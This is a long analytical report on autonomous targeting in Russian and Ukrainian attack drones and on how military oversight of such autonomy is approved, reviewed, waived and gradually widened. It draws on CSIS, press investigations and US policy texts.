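The Lancet, an attack drone made by the Russian company ZALA Aero, usually works with a separate reconnaissance drone. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the reconnaissance drone normally sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects a target, and the station then sends the target's coordinates and picture to the Lancet. A Lancet operator said in an interview that for the final approach he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles.

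A user's testimony therefore puts the Lancet on the lowest rung. Its maker, ZALA Aero, has credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, and upgrades with better recognition might suggest that software plays the decisive part once an attack has begun. Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of such a strike doubted this. They told CSIS that the drone's manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot, which points to a lower rung than the company's claims implied.

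The Molniya, a cheap plywood-and-foam drone, has a simpler form of target lock. After the operator locks on, its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version has this kind of guidance and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. The Molniya therefore matters more than rarer, more sophisticated drones for judging Russian practice as a whole.

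### V2U: from a SIM card to no link at all

The V2U is the Russian drone that analysts most often claim is fully autonomous. Ukraine's military intelligence agency first noticed it in September 2024 at a tank forces celebration in Kazan, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), and Just Security dates its deployment to February 2025. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, the agency stated in June 2025 that the drone has a Jetson Orin processor and can search for and select targets by itself, but only presumed that it navigates by computer vision.

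Outside analysts were more careful. Long War Journal wrote of a significant step "if these reports are true", and Calibre Defence made its inference about what the camera and computer could do together conditional on well-trained recognition models. Early V2Us had a modem with a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card, and operators could take manual control through the drone's camera, according to UNITED24 Media. A person might therefore have been flying a V2U that hit a truck in June 2025.

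In September 2025 Beskrestnov wrote that he had examined a third captured V2U without a modem and that the drone no longer had any communication channel, according to Телеграф's *Загроза майбутнього* (2026). CSIS reports the same of drones intercepted in October and November, and adds that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used network for detecting objects in images. Technicians have examined several of these drones, which makes this much better evidence than a single exhibit. It rules out remote control of the later versions, at least those that Ukrainians captured, and makes a search for a class of target the most natural explanation of the computer's purpose.

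The evidence of how the V2U has behaved is weaker. CSIS describes a reported case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the group chose its target autonomously. But V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July still contained modems, so operators may have seen the crowd and ordered the attack. Beskrestnov has also said that V2Us attacked crowds at a market, which may be the same incident. CSIS suggests that the drones recognise one another by painted wing markings, but says this is an inference.

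Sightings of V2Us also overstate the number of attacks, because one version is built for reconnaissance. Fakty's *Розвідник з ШІ* (2025) reported in August that this version had appeared in every sector of the front within a week. According to CSIS, it carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. That seems right for the later attack version, as long as "fully autonomous" means that the drone searches for a class of target in an area a person chose. Beskrestnov's example is a drone that flies along a road or railway and looks for something to attack, and no public evidence shows V2Us searching without such bounds.

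### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of machine target selection killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small fixed-wing drone flew into the city with about five others, none of them emitting radio signals. It hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Hindustan Times relays these findings from a New York Times investigation, which drew on air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators.

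The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in two of them. The contents were unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code specifying what developers had trained them to attack. Operators had launched the group towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. Investigators concluded that one drone's software most likely chose the propane tanks there, and that the drone then missed them.

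This comes much closer to proof than a Jetson on a workbench. The missing antennas rule out a pilot, and the code shows that the drones carried software for choosing targets. The words "most likely" in the finding leave open the possibility that a drone was given the petrol station's coordinates, flew there, missed and hit the same wall. But a search for a class of target is the better explanation, because there would be little reason to put that software in a disposable drone without intending to use it.

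The model of drone is less clear. Around the same time, Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and no control antenna, had struck a Ukrainian facility. He had seen this setup only in the V2U before, and believed that Russia was using the V2U to train its software. Lee later said that Russia was striking Zaporizhzhia with AI-equipped Molniyas, so the drone of 6 July may have been one. If so, the same cheap airframe is used both with a pilot and in a version that no one can steer, and readers can't tell which rung a drone is on from the name "Molniya" alone.

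Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. It may not have been the first such case. Earlier in 2026, CSIS had written of civilian casualties from the V2U, but no readable code was available from the May 2025 incident.

If the investigators are right, the software recognised what it had been trained to recognise, but the drone missed it. The deaths would then have resulted from poor aim and from people's decision to send drones they could not recall to a petrol station in a city. Misidentifying the target would be a different failure, for instance if the software had mistaken a water tank for a propane tank. No public investigation appears to have documented such an error, on either side, in a drone that selected its own target. That is weak reassurance, since Lee says that automatic recognition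 still makes a significant number of errors, and a drone without a link leaves a record only if someone recovers its computer intact.

Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that even a 25% error rate would not matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. That is true if the drones that miss hit an empty field, but if a quarter of the drones attack the wrong object, sending four times as many drones also quadruples the number of wrong strikes.

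### The highest rung with good evidence

There is good evidence that Ukraine routinely uses autonomy up to the level of suggested targets, where software finds and highlights an object and a person approves the attack. Some long-range strikes probably use class search, which fits the defence ministry's description and the account of at least one expert who stresses the operator's role. But no public record establishes that software picked the vehicle in a particular Ukrainian strike without anyone confirming it. The only evidence of anything close to open search is Kokhanovskyy's account of one trial.

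Class search is the highest level of autonomy that the evidence supports for Russian drones. The strike on Zaporizhzhia is direct evidence of it, and the captured V2Us without modems make its use likely from the autumn of 2025. It is plausible but unproven that the Geran selects its own targets, and the Lancet still appears to attack what its crew has chosen. Most Russian drones with any AI on board are probably Molniyas following an object that an operator marked. In an earlier assessment, ISW wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify the target. That is no longer true of every Russian drone, though it probably still describes most attacks by both armies.

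## What pushes the envelope outward?

Armed forces sometimes let a weapon do less than it can, so its abilities alone don't explain why they widen its use. The usual explanations are lost radio links, attacks too fast or numerous for a crew, a shortage of trained operators, rivalry with an enemy, and rewards for hits. These pressures overlap, but they explain different steps in the widening, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

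### What each pressure can explain

The evidence is best for lost links, because pilots' accounts, combat footage and the design of the drones all support this explanation. But jamming justifies only as much autonomy as a drone needs while it is out of contact. A drone that loses its pilot 300 metres from a truck has to follow the truck, while one that loses its pilot 20 km out, before anyone has seen a truck, has to search for one or give up. As jamming reaches further from the target, the same argument supports handing the drone a much larger decision.

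Jamming also doesn't explain every case in which a drone lacks a radio link to an operator. Early V2Us had a modem and later ones didn't, even though a modem lets an operator step in whenever the signal gets through. The designers may have wanted a drone that gives off no radio signals for defenders to detect.

The evidence that some attacks are too fast or numerous for people to handle comes mainly from air defence. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and found that several short-range ones reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly reacts in nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once, far more than a person could assess individually in that time.

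But these figures describe how fast the machine can react, not how much time a crew has. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably had about a minute. Speed also doesn't determine whether a weapon fires automatically. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for Britain's defence ministry, told Parliament that a person had to authorise even Phalanx to fire, although he didn't make clear whether each engagement needed separate authorisation.

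A shortage of people is a strong motive in Ukraine. CSIS reports that the armed forces want to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has far more of them, and because people tire and panic. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people still had to steer the machines remotely. A shortage of people is therefore a reason for autonomy, rather than remote control, mainly where skilled pilots are scarce. With the Patriot, automation partly caused a shortage of skill, because the Army came to trust the automatic mode and then cut its crews' training, which left them less able to do without it.

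Rivalry is the hardest of these pressures to isolate, because the enemy also does the jamming. CSIS lists competition with Russia among the forces shaping Ukrainian drones, alongside the market and Chinese export restrictions on components. It also says that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks, which gives makers a reason to hurry. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, says that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Rivalry explains the speed of development better than the move toward autonomy, since Russia and Ukraine also raced each other to adopt fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control.

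### Points for verified hits

Ukraine rewards hits through a formal scheme called ePoints. Units upload videos of their strikes, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, check them. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. For one claim in April, a brigade submitted the attack drone's view of a Russian soldier and then a surveillance drone's view of his body.

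The full list of point values is secret, but officials have disclosed some. Units earn 12 points for killing an infantryman, up from six. Wounding one earns eight, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*. Units spend the points on equipment in an online market. In The Independent's *Ukraine military using video game-style reward system*, Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister, called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", because units that kill more infantry get more drones, which they use to kill more infantry. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026), 95% of drone units have joined. They have ordered more than 500,000 drones with points, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

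The scheme affects autonomy only indirectly, because it awards points for hits regardless of who or what steered the drone. But if guidance raises a unit's hit rate from 15% to 75%, the same number of drones earns five times as many points, which gives the unit a reason to buy guided drones without being ordered to. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* announces a multiplier for innovative use of unmanned systems, which could reward a unit for delegating more to software, although the announcement doesn't mention autonomy. NDTV reports that Oleg Rogynskyy, the founder of the defence company Uforce, told The Times that the market also gives firms direct feedback on how their products perform in combat.

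The need for video has the opposite effect. A drone that searches without a link can't send back video of its own attack, so the ten drones in the "Terminator" trial would have earned nothing unless other drones had recorded the hits. While the two-video rule is in force, it favours target lock observed by a second drone over an unobserved search.

Public descriptions of the scheme include no deduction for hitting the wrong object. A strike on a civilian car would presumably earn zero points, the same as a miss.

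It is harder to establish whether the scheme has changed what units do. The Independent reports that drone units in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, double the figure of the previous October, after the government had doubled the reward for infantry targets. But Brave1's chief executive told The Washington Post that the new reward came after Russia had pulled back its vehicles at the front and begun sending small groups of infantry instead. That change would have raised the count even without the higher reward.

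*Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) gives the ministry's figures of about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, 2.4 times as many. The ministry has also claimed that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between the start of the year and September. If both claims are right and count the same kind of strike, the guided share of hits roughly quadrupled, from at most about a quarter in January. Units seeking points would produce that pattern, but so would cheaper modules or heavier jamming. Nearly every drone unit is in the scheme, so there are few units outside it for comparison.

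### Why a working weapon gets more to do

A weapon's success also encourages wider use, partly because the next step often takes little extra work. CSIS reports that Ukraine's add-on guidance modules also fit gun turrets on ground robots, and that they run small models that engineers can retrain quickly. Once a module recognises trucks well enough to refine a pilot's target lock, letting it choose which truck to target may take little more than new software. Getting it to choose reliably is much harder, but a unit can try it before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

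Each filmed hit can also improve the software. Averre reports that Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military AI, holds about five million labelled battlefield images, most of them from the armed forces' own video system. Britain and Denmark have arranged access to the platform for their own systems. Software trained on Ukrainian images may therefore be used in places with different vehicles and more civilians.

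Mistakes leave a much thinner record. If a share *e* of strikes hits the wrong object, and people trace a share *r* of those mistakes, the error rate on record is

$$e_{\text{recorded}} = r \times e.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 4% of strikes are wrong and people trace a tenth of those mistakes, so the recorded error rate is 0.4%. A unit then lets its drones search for targets without a link to an operator. The true error rate doubles to 8%, but without video people trace only a twentieth of the mistakes, so the recorded rate stays at 0.4%. A commander relying on that record would honestly report that the wider use had done no harm.

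Comparing each step only with the previous one hides the total growth in a similar way. Seven increases of 20% each would take a drone's lock-on distance from 300 metres to more than 1 km, but a reviewer who looked only at the latest increase would see a change of 20%.

These mechanisms make widening easy but not inevitable. AeroVironment, an American company, built its Switchblade 600 attack drone to keep pursuing a chosen target after losing contact. Just Security reports that operators of earlier versions did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. Anduril's Altius could reportedly carry out a whole attack on its own, but it waits for an operator to approve the target. By these accounts, users in both cases had more autonomy available than they used.

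Just Security adds that such restraint often reflects technical limits, such as the risk of hacking or of attacks on the wrong target. If so, it may end as software improves. The restraint in how the Switchblade is used is also modest, since its operators hand control to the drone for the final dive, roughly as target-lock pilots in Ukraine do. A unit that held back on autonomy despite heavy jamming and a shortage of pilots would be a stronger counterexample, and Ukraine's fibre-optic crews come closest to that.

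### How people get used to a risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* is the best-known account of how an organisation comes to accept a warning sign. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage them, but it damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the ring, concluded that it would have sealed the joint even with worse damage, and classed the problem as an acceptable risk. When later flights brought more damage, they accepted that too, citing their tests and the shuttles' safe returns. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster's maker warned that cold might stop the rings from sealing, but they couldn't prove it. Managers approved the launch, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven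 people aboard.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures rather than breaking rules or knowingly gambling with lives. Through those procedures, they came to accept a departure from the design as normal. So even a formal review of every step may not prevent the drift if each review starts from the last accepted result.

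The Patriot between 1991 and 2003 fits Vaughan's account well. Tests showed that the software misclassified aircraft, no friendly aircraft was lost, and the Army went on relying on it. Drones fit less well. NASA recovered its boosters and could measure the damage to each O-ring, but an attack drone usually destroys itself, so its unit may never see the warning sign, and people can't grow used to something they haven't noticed. NASA could also have waited for a warmer day, whereas a commander under attack may knowingly accept a risk because holding back would also lead to deaths. Finally, Vaughan worked backwards from a disaster. Organisations accept many anomalies that never lead to one, so finding the pattern in a weapons programme doesn't show that an accident is coming.

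Automation complacency occurs when a person supervising a machine stops checking it because it is usually right. In a 2010 review of the research, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency appears when people have other tasks competing for their attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. These findings readily apply to an air-defence supervisor doing several jobs at once, and probably to a drone pilot who approves targets highlighted by software. They don't apply to a drone that has lost its link, because it no longer has a human supervisor.

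Hoskins thinks incentives make the problem worse, because an operator who correctly agrees with the software pleases everyone, while one who correctly disagrees changes nothing. He therefore considers the "human in the loop" largely an illusion. That goes too far, since operators sometimes trust their equipment too little. Bode and Watts contrast the Patriot with the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's instruments had tracked the airliner's flight correctly, but the crew disregarded them.

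Complacency can also lead a commander to widen a weapon's use. If supervisors overrule only one alert in a thousand, either the software is very good or the supervisors have stopped checking the alerts. A commander who assumes the software is good may then put one supervisor in charge of four guns.

### Has air defence quietly set the standard?

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, argue that decades of using air defence systems have already set a norm for how much human control is enough. By a norm they mean a shared sense of what is appropriate, written down or not. In their account, successive upgrades moved operators from controlling the weapon to watching it, armed forces kept upgrading even after fatal mistakes, and watching came to seem normal. This happened long before diplomats began to debate "meaningful human control" at the UN in 2014. The danger, on this view, is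 that a future treaty will demand human control and governments will point to what they already do as proof that they comply.

Their evidence is the catalogue of 28 systems, which at least 60 countries have operated, and case studies of four systems that shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They also cite a 1987 US law that forbids ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision". Nobody has defined the phrase, and Hawley, the Army psychologist, described a requirement that "a warm body" at the controls could satisfy. Perhaps the most telling evidence is that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, judged in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate within meaningful human control. If even campaigners accept a supervisor with a few seconds to object, the standard has some influence.

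In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) argues that the ways armed forces design and operate weapons and train crews all shape what seems normal. Bode and Watts (2023) extend the argument to loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area before attacking, and say these also set problematic precedents.

The catalogue mostly describes what systems can do, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that a system may have an automatic mode that its crew doesn't use. They had no access to rules of engagement, relied partly on manufacturers' marketing, and call their entries indicative. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that major failures often prompted people to speak more openly. That makes failures easier to study than routine cases in which a crew correctly overruled the machine.

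Some of the cases are also weak evidence about automation. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 with a Tor-M1 missile system, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused the two. If so, a frightened crew with about ten seconds to decide made the mistake. The time pressure still matters, but the shootdown would not be an example of people deferring to a machine.

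The word "quietly" is also open to challenge. US policy openly exempts some defensive systems from senior review, so part of the standard is written down. Explicit rules have also moved toward tighter human control. Bode herself writes, in a 2025 paper for HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, that sufficient human control has become a recognised principle in several international initiatives. After 2003, the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own.

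Bode and Watts show convincingly that a few seconds of human supervision became common and that governments rarely debated it. They argue less convincingly that this practice causes governments to accept autonomy in other weapons. Stronger evidence would be officials citing Phalanx or the Patriot when they approve a drone that selects its own targets. The "Terminator" drones and the V2U have other, more immediate explanations.

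### Learning or creep?

One can reasonably argue that permitted use widens mostly because armed forces learn. They can't foresee every use of a weapon, and a commander who ignores what crews have learned wastes lives just as a careless one does. Phalanx moved ashore after trials and a safety check, and it protected people. Ukraine may now have better feedback than any army before it, with video of strikes, specialists who check them and engineers who adjust the design. It also doesn't adopt everything it tries. Kokhanovskyy says the "Terminator" drones never went into wider use. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules still prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target.

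Learning and creep can both produce a long run of successes, so success can't distinguish them. Other evidence can.

| What to look for | Points to learning | Points to creep |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | Someone stated beforehand which results would stop it | The justification came after crews had started |
| Conditions | Trials or records cover the new use | The good record comes from the old use |
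| Mistakes | Investigators look for wrong targets as well as hits | Units count only hits |
| Supervisors | They catch false targets planted to test them | They seldom object, and commanders take that as proof |
| Direction | Bad results sometimes narrow the limits | Limits only ever grow, or narrow only after deaths |

The row on mistakes requires more evidence than it may seem to. If investigators checked the targets of 300 attacks and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate 300 consecutive correct attacks would happen about one time in 20. If all the hits that Ukraine counted in October had come from such software, a 1% error rate would mean more than 2,500 wrong strikes in a month. The 300 attacks would also be weak evidence of the error rate in a different season, on a different front or in a town full of civilian trucks.

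By these standards, the Patriot's automatic mode before 2003 was closer to creep, while Ukraine's drones are a more mixed case. The hit counts and the defence ministry's trial of automatic guidance are reasonable evidence that guided drones hit what the pilot has marked. This supports wider use of target lock, but it does not support trusting software to choose targets, because a person chose them in those attacks.

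## Who approves each expansion?

Under US policy, three top Pentagon officials may have to approve new software for an autonomous weapon. A new order usually needs approval only from the commander who signs it, and new habits can form without anyone's approval. Ukraine's published controls mostly cover which products the armed forces may buy. Little is known about who approves Russian weapons that choose their own targets.

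### What senior review covers

Autonomous weapons that the directive does not exempt must pass senior review twice. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A prototype also needs the second review before units use it in operations, because the Department of Defense counts that use as fielding.

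The first review mostly covers plans. The officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. By the second review, they need evidence that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that crews can understand its limits. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and military planners supports the officials.

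Outsiders can't see the results of the Pentagon's weapon reviews. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore mostly don't know what officials have approved or whether units stay within those limits.

### Who decides that a change is substantial?

The directive requires a new senior review of a modified version of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected countermeasures differ substantially enough to put it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Like the original, the modified version must be reviewed both before development and before fielding.

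The directive doesn't define "substantially" or name anyone to judge it. The service that owns the weapon judges first, because the services submit weapons for review. A service can ask the working group whether a change needs senior approval, but it doesn't have to. When a service claims an exemption, Pentagon acquisition guidance must require it to document that decision. But the directive has no matching requirement for a service that decides a modified weapon still fits an old approval.

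Whether an expansion needs new approval depends largely on how broadly officials worded the first one. For example, if they approved a drone for attacks on "armoured vehicles in open country", software that lets it attack trucks in towns is clearly outside the approval. The same software may be allowed if the approval covers "military vehicles on land", and the service can then add it without asking again. A broad approval is reasonable if the tests were equally broad, but it leaves fewer occasions to review later expansions.

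Retrained software is harder to classify. Engineers can retrain a recognition network on thousands of new images without changing its code, and it may then pick out different objects. A service could truthfully say that the algorithm is the same. Judging the change by how the weapon behaves makes more sense, because the clause is meant to catch weapons that no longer match what officials approved, but its wording doesn't settle the matter.

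### Did the exemptions themselves grow?

Compared with the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the 2023 revision changed little overall, but it changed the exemptions more. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that the revision mainly brought clarity. Human Rights Watch, which considered the policy inadequate, also found no radical change.

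| Exempt from senior review | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, but on an unmanned platform the design must stop the weapon from choosing new targets if its link fails | Yes, if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously | Mixed |
| Targets of supervised defensive weapons | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning equipment | About the same |
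| Defence of bases with people in them | Local defence | Local defence, including by networked weapons located elsewhere | Wider |
| Defence of ships and vehicles with people aboard | Weapons on board | Weapons on board or on a network | Wider |
| Defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Yes, if an operator supervises and the targets are materiel | Wider |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic attacks on equipment, such as some electronic attacks | Yes | Yes | Same |

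The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles is the largest addition. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships are exempt only when they intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning very fast attacks or attacks by many weapons at once. The new exemption omits that condition, even though there is no crew to save. It still requires an operator who can intervene, so a weapon that kept firing after the vehicle lost contact with its operator probably wouldn't qualify.

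The lost-link rule matters most for drones that face jamming. A drone intended to find a new target after it loses its pilot needs senior review under both the 2012 and 2023 versions. The versions differ when nobody intends this but the design allows it, for example when a drone loses sight of one truck and locks on to another. Such a drone could need review under the 2012 version, which exempted only designs that prevented the substitution. The 2023 exemption depends on what people intended. The general rule that a weapon must break off or ask the operator again still applies, but a service can decide without consulting the three officials that the drone meets it.

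The 2023 text is stricter in two other ways. It adds a clause on modified versions, and it now explicitly requires senior review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Overall, the revision exempted more defensive weapons from senior review but tightened control over later changes to weapons that require it.

### The urgent-need waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive one or both senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", as Breaking Defense pointed out in 2023.

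The waiver has become easier to request. The 2012 version of the directive said that the under secretary for policy, the under secretary then in charge of acquisition, "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could request it, which suggests that they had to ask jointly. Now any one of four officials can ask. The 2012 version also didn't allow legal review to be waived, and the 2023 version has no such exception. Legal review is probably still required, because a part of the directive that the waiver doesn't cover separately requires the services to carry it out.

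The waiver clause sets no expiry date and doesn't require anyone to complete the skipped review once the emergency is over. If the weapon works, a commander who has relied on it for a year will have little reason to request a review that could take it away, and its hits will look like a substitute for that review.

### Why an order or a habit may trigger nothing

Combatant commanders are formally required to make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions from senior review without specific approval. A commander who told a semi-autonomous drone's crew to let it search for targets would need that approval even if the drone already had the search software. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", so a changed order could be enough to make them operate autonomously.

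Senior officials review a weapon at development and at fielding. The weapon has usually passed both stages by the time a commander changes an order, so no scheduled review will cover the change, and someone in the chain of command has to notice it.

In the invented example of the base with four guns, little needs approval from Washington. When the maker adds software that recognises drones, the guns are still supervised weapons for defending a base, so they stay exempt from senior review. The change still needs ordinary acquisition approval, a legal review and whatever retesting the rules require. When drones start arriving at night, the base commander signs an order. One supervisor then starts watching all four guns without anyone's signed approval. This may breach the combatant commander's duty to use weapons in line with their testing and training, but officials outside the base might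 not learn of it until something went wrong.

A commander can also go beyond the exemption without realising it, because the directive doesn't define "time-critical". A fast missile surely qualifies, but a single slow drone arguably doesn't. If it doesn't, automatic fire at it would require senior approval. If crews routinely leave the guns on automatic for such drones, they in effect decide what the term means.

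Before a weapon subject to senior review is fielded, the directive requires the three officials to verify that a monitoring system will detect changes in "use" as well as in the operating environment and data. The monitoring rule for all weapons, including those exempt from the review, mentions only changes in design or operating environment. Crews of exempt defensive guns can therefore start using them in new ways without triggering the rule, and automatic fire is most established on these weapons.

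### The update due in September

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The Pentagon has not published or announced an update. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump's AI mandate*, from the week of the deadline, treated the update as still to come.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without publishing the new version. An unpublished revision would be unusual for this directive, since the department cleared the 2023 version for public release, but it isn't far-fetched. NDTV reported that the Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, and the only edition of that doctrine available online dates from 2018. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest known version, and there is no basis yet for saying what any update changed.

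The White House's instructions call for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer or faster reviews. But they also require rigorous testing and AI that is "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. That definition would be hard to meet on each flight if a drone searches for targets after losing its link, but a programme as a whole could meet it as long as someone studied the results and corrected the software afterwards.

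NSPM-11 also orders an annual review of the directive, which should help the rules keep up with technology. That review does not cover individual weapons, so a drone that officials approved in 2024 could stay in service through several editions of the directive without anyone comparing its current use with its original approval.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth with six sets of questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He wanted to know:

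- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when software only recommends targets
- whether the department had assessed if adversaries would use autonomous-weapon incidents to undermine US access to bases and airspace in allied countries, and whether it would share the assessment
- how it was balancing rapid adoption with protection against enemies who manipulate the weapons to cause such incidents
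- what protected civilians in host countries
- whether, and how often, it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory
- who was responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body working on these weapons, had dedicated staff for it

No reply to Gallego's questions appears to be public. The questions cover the consequences of a rushed revision well, and the second raises a point reviewers could easily miss, that an enemy may gain more from provoking a mistake than from shooting the drone down. But Gallego did not ask who decides whether a change is substantial or how often the department has used the waiver.

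Congress could put parts of the policy into law, which would make them harder for the Pentagon to relax. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 8 June, would do this by setting design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee, and it won't bind anyone unless it becomes law.

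The update could also change what counts as a weapon. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that just recommends targets may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, a change to targeting software could need approval even if the drones and missiles it directs stayed the same.

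### Project Agincourt and the commanders

Hegseth launched Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027. In a 19 October letter, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, called for giving combatant commanders more freedom to choose autonomous systems that suit their region, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

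So far, the project appears to give combatant commanders more say over which weapons they get, but no new authority to widen a weapon's engagement envelope. MeriTalk's account mentions no power to skip senior review, and the known rules still require commanders to get specific approval before they use a weapon outside the exemptions.

West and Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the department expands and which it cuts. This may put pressure on the reviews, because senior review has to come before a weapon is fielded, and therefore before it is used in combat. If units try out an autonomous mode in combat and officials then treat its success as grounds for approval, they will have reversed that order.

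The project's leaders are also seeking more authority for the new command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets a 31 December deadline for conferring with Congress on acquisition and "service-like" powers. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Senior review is established by the department's own policy, so Hegseth could in principle reassign that too, but there is no public sign that he has.

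A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The organisation most eager to use these weapons would help judge whether they were ready. Having testers and users report to the same commander could speed up corrections, but it would also make an independent second opinion more important.

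### Ukraine approves products more visibly than uses

Ukraine appears to have no public equivalent of senior review. The best-documented formal step is codification, in which the defence ministry gives a product an official code that allows large state orders. Units can also spend their ePoints on drones of their choice on the Brave1 market.

Front-line use can come before official approval. Pilots were flying with the TFL-1 guidance module about six months before the press reported that the ministry had certified it, though the ministry may have certified it some time before those reports.

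This order has advantages in a war where jamming changes quickly, because a review that took a year might approve a module that no longer worked. Approving the product is also a fairly good control for target lock, because a pilot still marks each target. It is a weaker control for a drone that searches for a class of object, since the danger then depends mostly on where and when a unit launches the drone.

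The ministry's rules set the limits on use and reportedly require a person to verify the target. How these rules reach the commander who orders the launch is not public. The ministry's description of long-range drones that search a grid does not mention an operator confirming the target, but it may have left that step out. If the description is complete, the ministry has either made an exception or counts the choice of grid as enough verification. In the second case, it would have widened the permitted use by reinterpreting a rule, without a new rule for anyone to review.

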